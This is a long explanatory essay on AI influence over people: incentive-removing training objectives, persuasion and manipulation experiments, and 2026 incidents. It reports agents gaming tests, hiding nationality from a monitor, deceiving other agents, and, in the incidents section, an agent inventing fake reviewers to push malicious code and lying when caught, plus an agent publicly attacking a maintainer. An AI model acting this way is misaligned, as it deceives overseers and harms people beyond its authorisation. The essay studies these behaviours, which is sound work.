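Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to sway them in many directions. This is a hypothesis about people that the mathematics neither supports nor undermines.

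### Counting only some effects of an action

A path-specific objective credits an action with the reward it would earn if the delicate state had followed the course it would have taken under a default action. Write U(a, z) for the total reward when the agent takes action a and the delicate state follows course z. Write Z(a) for the course that action a actually produces, and ā for the default action. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z(a)). The path-specific objective is, apart from a constant:

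V(a) = U(a, Z(ā))

Suppose the default is to recommend cookery to Tess. Sailing then gets credit only for the 4 clicks it would receive if she had the preferences she would have developed after cookery.

| What the app gets credit for | Cookery | Sailing | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Sailing |
| All clicks except those from its direct effect on Tess's preferences | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Sailing |
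| Clicks with Tess's preferences as they would be under the default | 5 | 4 | Cookery |

In the middle row, the designers think only of direct control, so they cut the arrow from the recommendation to Tess's preferences but leave the one from Ivan's advice. The app still earns 7 by recommending sailing, because Ivan does all the influencing.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider an agent that acts repeatedly in a world with a delicate part and a remaining part, which they call robust. At each step, the agent's action and both parts of the world can influence both parts at the next step. In their proof, they first let a fixed policy choose the agent's later actions, so that only the present decision is open. They then remove every later arrow into the delicate state from the agent's action and from the robust state. No directed path now leads from the decision to the delicate state, so by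 Everitt and colleagues' test the agent can have no instrumental control incentive over it.

Training an agent on V is the same as training it to maximise ordinary reward in the diagram with the arrows cut. Wherever the proof cuts an arrow, the delicate state receives the input that arrow would have carried under the default action. The delicate state therefore follows Z(ā) whatever the agent does, while everything else responds to the agent's real action. So the cut diagram shows the incentives of an agent that maximises V.

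The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the app can still notice that Tess likes cookery and recommend it. In a small simulation, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt put a person on a short path beside a river. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns 1, and taking the short path earns 10 once the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state and the objective fixes it at its present value, the agent takes the long path and earns 1. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because its objective starts from the new situation. This flexibility is useful in most cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

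This indifference distinguishes the method from a penalty for having an impact on people, which gives an agent a reason to keep them as they are. If Tess takes up sailing on her own, an app penalized for changes in her tastes might try to discourage her, while an app with a path-specific objective has no reason to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) similarly say they often prefer an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, since good arguments and evidence should be able to change people's minds.

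### A simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built the simulation in which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their objective. At each step, a user arrives, a recommender chooses what type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. By assumption, people become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. Types of user who like their recommendations also come back more often, and other types less often.

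A recommender can get more accurate by learning what users like, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues trained each recommender only to predict the next click, so it couldn't learn that today's article affects tomorrow's users. They then added population-based training, which runs many recommenders at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection can favour recommenders that happen to have made their users predictable.

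Accuracy rose faster with selection, but users' interests also changed faster and ended up further from where they started. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. This suggests that an incentive can have little visible effect until a system is good enough to exploit it, so tests on weak systems could miss the problem.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving recommenders between copies of the simulated world, so that none would benefit for long from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but not with the simulated users.

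Farquhar, Carey and Everitt ran a version with ten types of user and ten types of article for 2,000 steps, selecting among the recommenders every ten steps. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since it seems fair to earn loyalty through good service. They changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, but not how each recommender learned. The new score measured how well a recommender would have done if users' interests had followed a default course.

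They tried three defaults: interests that stayed at their starting values, interests that would have developed under random recommendations, and interests in which each user's favourite topic grew slightly stronger at every step. Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted less under all three than under ordinary selection, and the default based on random recommendations worked slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Moving recommenders between worlds reduced drift at first, but eventually increased both drift and the recommenders' accuracy.

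The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests but didn't stop it. Even completely random recommendations changed those interests somewhat, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often and so changes their interests faster, whatever its incentives. The method is safe only if interests are stable, and the simulated ones aren't. The experiment also favoured the method, because the researchers had written the equations for the users and could calculate what would have happened under each default, whereas nobody has such equations for real people.

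### Influence that remains without an incentive

The app can still change Tess's preferences as a side effect, even when it has no incentive to control them. Suppose Ivan also watches the sailing video and adds 2 clicks. These don't depend on Tess's preferences, so the path-specific objective counts them. Sailing now gets credit for 4 + 2 = 6 clicks against 5 for cookery, so the app recommends it. Ivan then talks Tess into sailing, just as before.

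Removing an incentive therefore helps most when an option is attractive because it changes people's preferences. A commenter on the essay *Counterfactual control incentives* describes a website that plans a series of five links for a user, who leaves if she doesn't follow one. She follows each link about cats with probability 50%. She follows the first link about pandas with probability 40%, but if she does, she becomes fascinated by pandas and follows the other four. Five panda links then earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat links earn about 0.97. If the website has to calculate as though her opinion of pandas never changed, it expects the panda links to earn about 0.66 clicks, and it chooses cats.

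Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that influence can persist in a more troubling way. Their example is a mobile game whose AI picks opponents for new players. A player who loses to somebody with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon decided the match and buy one. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for this kind of matchmaking. Suppose the designers apply Everitt and colleagues' remedy, so that the AI has to predict purchases as though the player still ranked the weapons as she did before the match.

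The remedy works if the match changes nothing else that matters. For example, a game might sell a plain sword and a flashy one that costs more but is no better. A player who loses to an opponent with the flashy sword overrates it, but the AI must now calculate as though she doesn't. It predicts that she will buy the plain sword whichever opponent it picks, so it has no reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy one.

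The remedy can fail if the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace. A player who loses to the mace overrates it and also learns something about how to fight with one. These two changes always occur together in the AI's data, so the data can't show which of them leads to purchases. If the AI attributes the purchases to the player's new knowledge, holding her ranking of the weapons fixed makes no difference to its predictions, and it will keep matching new players with opponents who carry maces, as it did before the remedy.

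In a reply to the essay, the researchers whose method it criticises agreed that an agent without a control incentive can still influence a variable as a side effect. They renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

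Armstrong's answer seems right about what could happen in practice, but it doesn't refute the theorem. The theorem concerns an agent whose reward comes from correctly calculating what would happen with the original ranking. The AI in the mace example gets that calculation wrong, and it can't learn of the mistake from its data because everyone in the data who learns to use a mace also overrates it.

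Another commenter replied that the designers could also treat the player's knowledge as delicate. They could do the same for every channel that carries the same information, but each step would remove some legitimate way for the AI to be useful. At the extreme, the commenter observed, it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

### What the designers have to know

A poor choice of default can undo the method. Suppose the app already tends to recommend sailing, and its designers take that habit as the default. Tess's default preferences then already include Ivan's influence, so sailing gets credit for all 7 clicks. If her taste for sailing doesn't affect how much she clicks on cookery, cookery still gets 5, and the app goes on recommending sailing. It has no incentive to change her preferences, but it is still rewarded for the change already built into the default. Farquhar, Carey and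 Everitt therefore recommend taking the default from a policy that people already trust. Estimates of how preferences drift "naturally" also matter here, and Carroll and colleagues found these very hard to make when defining harm.

Designers also need a correct diagram. If they don't realise that the recommendation affects what Ivan says, they may treat his advice as a background event and use his actual advice to calculate Tess's preferences. The app then gets credit for 7 clicks again, although the designers believe they have cut every path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires people to know the causal relationships and that their diagrams don't represent relationships that change over time well. The designers of a recommender usually know how they calculate its reward, but they know much less about who talks to whom.

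Even with a correct diagram, designers usually can't use experiments to measure the quantity that the objective requires. When Ivan adds 2 clicks of his own, scoring sailing requires knowing what would happen if he reacted to the video, so that his own clicks count, while Tess's preferences developed as if he hadn't reacted. The designers can run one trial in which Ivan sees the video and another in which he doesn't, but he can't both talk to Tess about sailing and not talk to her in the same trial.

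Farquhar, Carey and Everitt draw on a general theorem that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect if the action influences a variable that affects the outcome both along a path the designers want to count and along one they want to ignore. In their general diagram, this happens as soon as effects extend beyond a single step. This is hard to avoid when control is indirect, because an intermediary usually does more than the one thing the designers want to exclude. Designers can still calculate the effect in a simulation, where they can set each variable separately, or estimate it under extra assumptions they can't fully check against the data.

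They also have to measure what they want to protect. A recommender records Tess's clicks rather than her preferences, and a model of her original tastes might have very little data to learn from. Carey and colleagues had suggested learning from only one post per user, so that earlier recommendations couldn't affect the clicks. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's essay objected that this would discard most of the useful data and could make recommendations much worse.

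Finally, someone has to decide what counts as delicate. In their simulation, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt protected users' interests but not their loyalty, and the maker of an addictive app could defend almost anything as building loyalty.

### Tests on language models

No one seems to have published a test of a path-specific objective on a language model. Some recent work examines how incentives affect these models or removes incentives by a related method.

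*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading language models on six tasks. The models' manipulation varied with the incentive in a bargaining task and a committee task, where the incentive was part of the task's structure. In an inbox-sorting task, the researchers correctly predicted that the incentive would have no effect. They conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt isn't enough to make a model act on it. A test that only tells a model it will earn points for persuading someone may therefore reveal little about what the model would do when the task itself rewards persuasion. These are incentives within a task, whereas the diagrams above describe the reward that shapes a system during training.

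In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues test a training method of the same name, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing the action's results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over any later state or reward.

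MONA requires less knowledge of the diagram than a path-specific objective does. Designers don't have to say which variables are delicate, because the method removes credit for all later effects, whichever variables they pass through. However, the agent can learn only plans that make sense to the overseer, so it may miss good plans that nobody would have thought of.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and now outdated model, using the same feedback at each step as in ordinary training. In one task, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

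In another task, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the model's score, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the rewritten text. Its decisions changed when the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, whereas the MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

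The loan task also produced a case of indirect control. In one version of MONA, the approval for a summary came from letting a second, frozen model make the loan decision and then scoring the result. The model in training got no reward from its own later decisions, but it could get reward from the frozen model's. It learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. The frozen model wasn't learning, but its responses were predictable, like Ivan's when he repeats whatever he read that morning. As with the arrow from Ivan's advice to Tess's preferences, the designers had removed one route to the reward and left another that ran through an intermediary.

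MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the overseer in a single step, for example by making a bad action look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining MONA with other methods. They think a single misleading action is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over several steps, but that difference may offer little protection against a system that can persuade its overseer in one message.

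The quality of the overseer's judgement matters too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a simple grid world in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original results, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's runs lasted at most about 3,000 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the agent may have had too little training to succeed at the task or to discover how to cheat.

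## Experiments: how well AI systems influence people and other AI agents

A reward that encourages an AI system to influence people matters only if the system is good at it. Researchers measure this mainly with randomised trials, which randomly assign some people to talk to a system that is trying to influence them and others not to. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by Gausen about her team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, explains why such trials are worth running. An automated test can show that a model writes persuasive arguments, but their effect depends on who reads them, what the reader already thought and how long the conversation lasts.

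### Winning an argument with a stranger

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to persuade by providing information.

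| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Shift in opinion beyond the comparison group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | several models | about 13 |

The researchers gave the humans plenty of help. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive people in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's views, and what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. In the first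 two experiments, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the shift in opinion. But this is a correlation between group averages, and the limits on length and speed may also have changed other things about the conversations.

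False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. When a larger share of a persuader's claims was false, participants were hardly more likely to feel that the persuader had lied. They knew much less about where the claims came from than the judge in the game-theory section, who could protect herself because she knew exactly how the prosecutor had designed his test.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional fundraisers, or, in the comparison group, to an AI system about something else. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

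In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. For people from the first three experiments, this was five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. People from the fourth experiment received a new £1 to divide, and the AI and the fundraisers no longer had a detectable effect.

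The main weakness is that the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger, with only £1 at stake. Humans might also do better face to face, or with people who already trust them.

### Steering people towards a worse choice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI system could lead people to choices that were bad for them. The 233 participants were given hypothetical situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers, for example, included one over the stated budget and one with a low price but an expensive subscription.

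Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A neutral agent tried to help. The researchers gave a manipulative agent a hidden goal, expressed as a score of 100 points if the participant preferred one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and zero for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

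In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent and 41.5% with the agent that also had tactics, compared with 12.8% with the neutral agent. For purchases, they did so in around 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. The neutral agent's rate for purchases is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, though it is large with either figure.

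The tactics added little to the number of harmful switches, and they may have made the agent's hidden motives easier to notice. Of the participants who discussed purchases with the tactical agent, 28.9% mentioned signs of hidden motives without being asked about them. The figure was 13.2% for the simpler manipulative agent and zero for the neutral one. Most participants still described both manipulative agents as helpful.

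Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. That is a fair reading of the comparison between the two manipulative agents, but even the simpler one was given each participant's personality scores and was instructed to reason about the person's beliefs and vulnerabilities before replying. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may give in more easily over a nameless fitness tracker that they will never have to pay for.

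*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used higher apparent stakes and far more people. It reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants believed they could sign a real petition, or spend part of their bonus on a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement.

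One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI system.

The researchers measured separately how often the model used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their minds or acted. In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, when the model was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. With or without those instructions, the model did better than the cards at strengthening or reversing people's opinions on policy and at getting them to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the two conditions. Neither condition had a significant effect on donations.

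Results on the other topics were more mixed. On investment, the openly manipulative version did better only at strengthening opinions that people already held. On health, it was better at reversing opinions, while the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen them. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A safety test on one topic in one country may therefore be a poor guide to other topics and countries.

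People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged a group of people. The model chose when to use each tactic, so it isn't clear which caused which. For example, it may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. Google DeepMind (2026), the researchers' employer, suggests in its summary that certain tactics may be more likely to lead to harm, but says this needs further research.

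The cards are a weak comparison for studying manipulation, because even an honest conversation lets people ask questions and can hold their attention in ways a card can't. Sabour and colleagues' neutral agent isolates the effect of the hidden goal much better. Akbulut and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", because it includes changes of mind that had nothing to do with manipulation.

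Counting a model's manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much it influences people. A company that trained its model to stop using guilt trips would lower the count, but might not change the model's influence at all.

### Secrets and attachment

The UK AI Security Institute has studied nearly 100,000 people in such trials, according to Gausen. About 77,000 took part in persuasion experiments, where she reports that frontier models produced an increase of 12 to 16 percentage points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Larger models were more persuasive, but their team could also train small, openly available models to match the most advanced ones, so restricting access to the best models would do less to limit persuasion.

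Another 16,000 people played games in which they had a secret and a reason not to share it if their partner was an AI system. Gausen describes the AI systems as superhuman at getting people to reveal these secrets. A planner could use this ability to learn about its target. A prosecutor who doesn't know a judge's standard for convicting has to be cautious, but an AI system that can get people to reveal such things could tailor its influence more precisely.

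The institute also followed 3,500 people for a month while they talked to AI systems that researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship more or less strongly. People came to want the conversations more while enjoying them less, and they grew most attached to systems that sought a relationship moderately. Their mood improved right after emotional conversations, but they got no lasting psychological benefit. A company that trains a system on users' immediate reactions could therefore make users more attached without intending to, and without making them better off.

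The talk is short and omits much of what a reader would need to judge these results, including the comparison conditions in the games. Gausen's argument for using real people has some independent support. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people.

### Whether persuading individuals can have large effects

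Sceptics think there is a fairly low limit to how persuasive anyone can be, because people's reactions depend on mood and circumstance, and because people push back when they notice that somebody wants something from them. Expert advisers offer some evidence for this. Many have biases and interests of their own, and they influence the officials they advise without controlling them. Large changes in public opinion also require reaching a great many people, most of whom aren't paying attention.

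The experiments support much of this. At human speed, the AI systems only tied with coached debaters, so there is little evidence that they can write irresistible arguments. Most of the effect on opinions faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues also accept that how many people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is, and it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a political conversation without paying them.

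But slow decay offers little protection when, as in herding, the planner has to get people past the threshold only once. The participants who gave money to Save the Children didn't get it back when the effect wore off, and the same is true of people who cast a vote, sign a document or reveal a password.

AI systems also reduce the staff time needed to reach people. A campaign would need about 233,000 hours of work, or more than a hundred full-time staff for a year, to hold a million 14-minute conversations one at a time. An AI system could hold many of them at once. People also already start conversations with chatbots, including about politics, so the planner might not have to initiate contact.

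The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI system whose advice is so useful that trusting it is nearly always the right decision. The question is then whether anybody notices the occasional slanted advice and cares enough to look into it. The essay argues that sceptics wrongly picture persuasion as coming from a salesman, whom people know to resist.

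Two studies give some evidence for the first half of that picture. Most of Sabour and colleagues' participants found the manipulative agents helpful, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants couldn't tell when claims were false. But nobody in either study had received months of good advice before the bad advice. The institute's month-long study looked at repeated contact, but Gausen reports its effects on attachment and well-being, not on how easily people could be persuaded of something else.

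The sceptics are probably right about lasting changes of opinion after a single conversation with a stranger, but the evidence doesn't support extending their view to one-off decisions or to advisers people have come to rely on. It also matters who is persuaded. A small average effect on thousands of strangers is harmless if each decides only for herself, but changing one person's mind could do harm if that person has the authority to release a payment or the access to copy a secret file. Gausen makes this point about AI safety in general, where several of the feared scenarios, including the theft of a model's parameters, require the system to persuade a human first.

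### When the target is another AI agent

An AI agent might soon take that person's place. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models interact and instructed one to persuade, deceive or coerce the other. In settings where one agent had to approve another's requests, every model they tested turned some rejections into approvals. They also studied two settings in which the agents were equals.

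In one of these experiments, two agents, an influencer and a target, exchanged up to 12 messages to arrange a meeting for their users. The influencer scored 1 if it got the time its user preferred, 0.5 for an acceptable time, and 0 for an inconvenient time or no meeting. Six models acted as influencers and three as targets, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, and each pair held 100 negotiations for each method. For comparison, the researchers told the influencer to negotiate fairly, and it got its user's preferred time in 2.7% of those negotiations.

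| Instruction to the influencer | Preferred time | Another time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.8% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% |

Deception raised the influencer's average score by almost 0.3. It helped in 15 of the 18 pairs and hurt in none. Smith and colleagues note that a deceiver has to find something its target can't check. The other entries in a stranger's calendar are presumably hard to check.

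Persuasion and coercion also won the preferred time far more often than fair negotiation did, but many of those negotiations failed. With persuasion, the average score hardly changed. The target in most of the failures was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the influencer then turned down. Holding out for a compromise is a reasonable defence against pressure, though it left both users without a meeting. It doesn't protect a target that believes a lie and sees no reason to hold out. The coercion runs allowed only eight messages, so some of their failures may have come from reaching that limit.

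The other setting resembles an automated research laboratory. Two agents worked on training a strong AI model with supervision from a weaker one, and they shared a forum, a leaderboard and a set of files. In some runs, one agent had a hidden instruction to persuade the other to take up an unproductive line of research. A separate, smaller model then read the second agent's work and rated how far its final direction had moved towards that line. Smith and colleagues counted a move of at least halfway as a change of direction.

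The hidden instruction made such changes 21 percentage points more common than in runs where the agents collaborated without it. This comparison matters because honest agents also influence each other. The effect was statistically clear in 12 of the 23 pairs and reversed in none.

The size of the effect depended mostly on which model was doing the influencing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the rate by more than 62 points when its colleague was another copy of itself. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast also had large effects on most of their targets, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini had little or none. Conversations could last up to 16 turns, and shorter ones showed much less influence, so a safety test that stopped after a few messages could miss a model that would succeed given more time.

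The redirected agents did AI safety research, so the result is relevant to plans to hand such work to AI systems. However, the influencers had explicit instructions, so the experiment shows that they were able to redirect other agents but not how often a model would try this unprompted. The measure also depends on one small model's judgement of what counts as a change of direction. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and Smith and colleagues did little to control for this.

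### Refusing the advice and ending up there anyway

Refusing a bad suggestion may not be enough if more suggestions follow. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated 250 AI agents moving around a simplified New York City. The 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach a destination, while the 100 "Red" agents talked to them along the way and tried to send them past billboards. Agents couldn't see each other's colours, so Blue agents had to decide whose directions to trust.

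All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The researchers then trained them over ten rounds on examples of good and bad behaviour from earlier simulations. Blue agents' success rate at reaching their destinations rose from 46.0% before training to 57.3% after the last round. They also became more likely to follow honest directions from other Blue agents.

In every round, Blue agents rejected more than 90% of the suggestions to go to a billboard, yet most of them eventually visited one. Even in the safest round, 70.7% did, and more agents reached their destinations in a different round. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the remaining danger is mostly "delayed or indirect compromise" rather than immediate obedience.

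Simple arithmetic shows how both figures can be true. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of following each bad suggestion, independent of the others. After 12 suggestions, the chance that it has followed at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. A persistent planner doesn't need a clever argument to influence such an agent. Many safety tests count refusals, which would make the agent look much safer than it is.

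The 70.7% includes every Blue agent that reached a billboard, including any that wandered past one on their own, so it probably overstates how many the Red agents manipulated. Individual cases were also hard to judge. Three AI models read a sample of the journeys and agreed fairly well on whether an agent was heading for its goal, but very little on whether it had resisted manipulation. Results from a model as small as Qwen3-4B are also a poor guide to what larger models would do.

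### Acting through somebody else

A Red agent talks to its target directly. Experiments on indirect action have mostly studied the person who delegates. The economists John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber reported in 2010 that people shared less money with a stranger when they could pick an agent to divide it for them than when they divided it themselves. Two years later, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found that people were punished less for an unfair decision when they delegated it, because much of the punishment fell on the delegate. In Li's model of governments and newspapers, the newspaper likewise takes part of the blame.

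Nils Köbis and colleagues extended this work to machines in *Nature* in 2025. Their participants could earn more by misreporting die rolls, and they cheated more when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by giving it a general goal or examples to learn from, without telling it exactly what to do. When participants explicitly asked for full cheating, AI models were much more likely than human agents to comply. Misreporting die rolls for small sums is very different from fraud, but the experiment suggests that using a machine as an intermediary can make dishonest requests easier to make and less likely to be refused.

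The manipulation studies contain a similar chain, although the researchers don't describe them that way. Sabour and colleagues chose the harmful option, GPT-4o talked to the participant, and the participant made the choice. Similarly, a shop that gave its assistant a hidden preference for expensive products would be the planner, with the assistant as its intermediary. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility on a larger scale. If both sides in a political contest use the same persuasive AI systems, the companies that build those systems could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

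None of these experiments tests whether an AI system can choose an intermediary and influence it to change what a separate target does. Smith and colleagues say that they tested only pairs, and that their results don't address influence that spreads or builds up among many agents. The loan experiment with MONA came somewhat closer, because one model learned to sway another's decisions, but the second model had no one else to influence.

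Hackenburg and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much influence an AI system would lose by working through a human intermediary. Suppose the AI completely wins over an ordinary person, who then argues its case by text to a stranger. In the experiment, ordinary workers moved opinions by 4.7 points and AI systems by about 13. The AI would therefore lose nearly two thirds of the effect it could have had by talking to the stranger itself, even if its recruit always agreed to help.

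An AI system might have more influence on someone through a friend than by arguing with them directly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and their experiment used only strangers. Ivan may be a worse debater than any AI system and still be the best way to reach Tess, because she trusts him. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear an argument either from an AI system or from a friend whom the system had already persuaded.

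## Incidents: AI agents that acted on or through others

In most of the experiments above, researchers told AI systems to influence somebody. In several incidents from 2026, AI agents tried to influence people or other agents while working on a different task, apparently without anyone telling them to. None of these incidents had a comparison group, and most public information about them comes from the people and organisations involved.

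### Invented colleagues for a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models by asking them to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 such runs with seven models in July 2026. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent affected or tried to affect real people or organisations through unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

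In the worst incident, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. Then a user of GitHub, where the agent had proposed the change, publicly identified the code as malicious. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the agent claimed it had included the code by accident and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look like independent feedback. The maintainer rejected the code.

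The agent was the planner and the maintainer was its target. The invented people had no conduct of their own, so this was direct control disguised as control through intermediaries. The disguise could help because independent endorsements are stronger evidence than a writer's praise for their own code. If a genuine reviewer is twice as likely to endorse good code as bad code, three independent endorsements multiply the odds that the code is good by eight, but three from whoever wrote the code shouldn't change the odds, because the writer would have posted them either way.

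The agent also meant to use the maintainer as an intermediary. It wanted approval only to get its code into software that others use, which it hoped would help it solve the challenge.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. It is hard to estimate from these counts how often a model behaves this way, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent if some agents built on what others had left behind.

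The test conditions also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, and it can't yet say when the main agent understood that its actions were real. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation can still plan to deceive a maintainer, but such a plan is weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it knew to be real.

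AISI has an interest in how people judge its mistakes, and it declined Scientific American's interview requests. But GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its rules, and AISI says it plans to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review the incident.

### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

Another maintainer became a target in February 2026. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had proposed a change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and because the maintainers had reserved that task for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping. In the discussion of its code, it also told him to "judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

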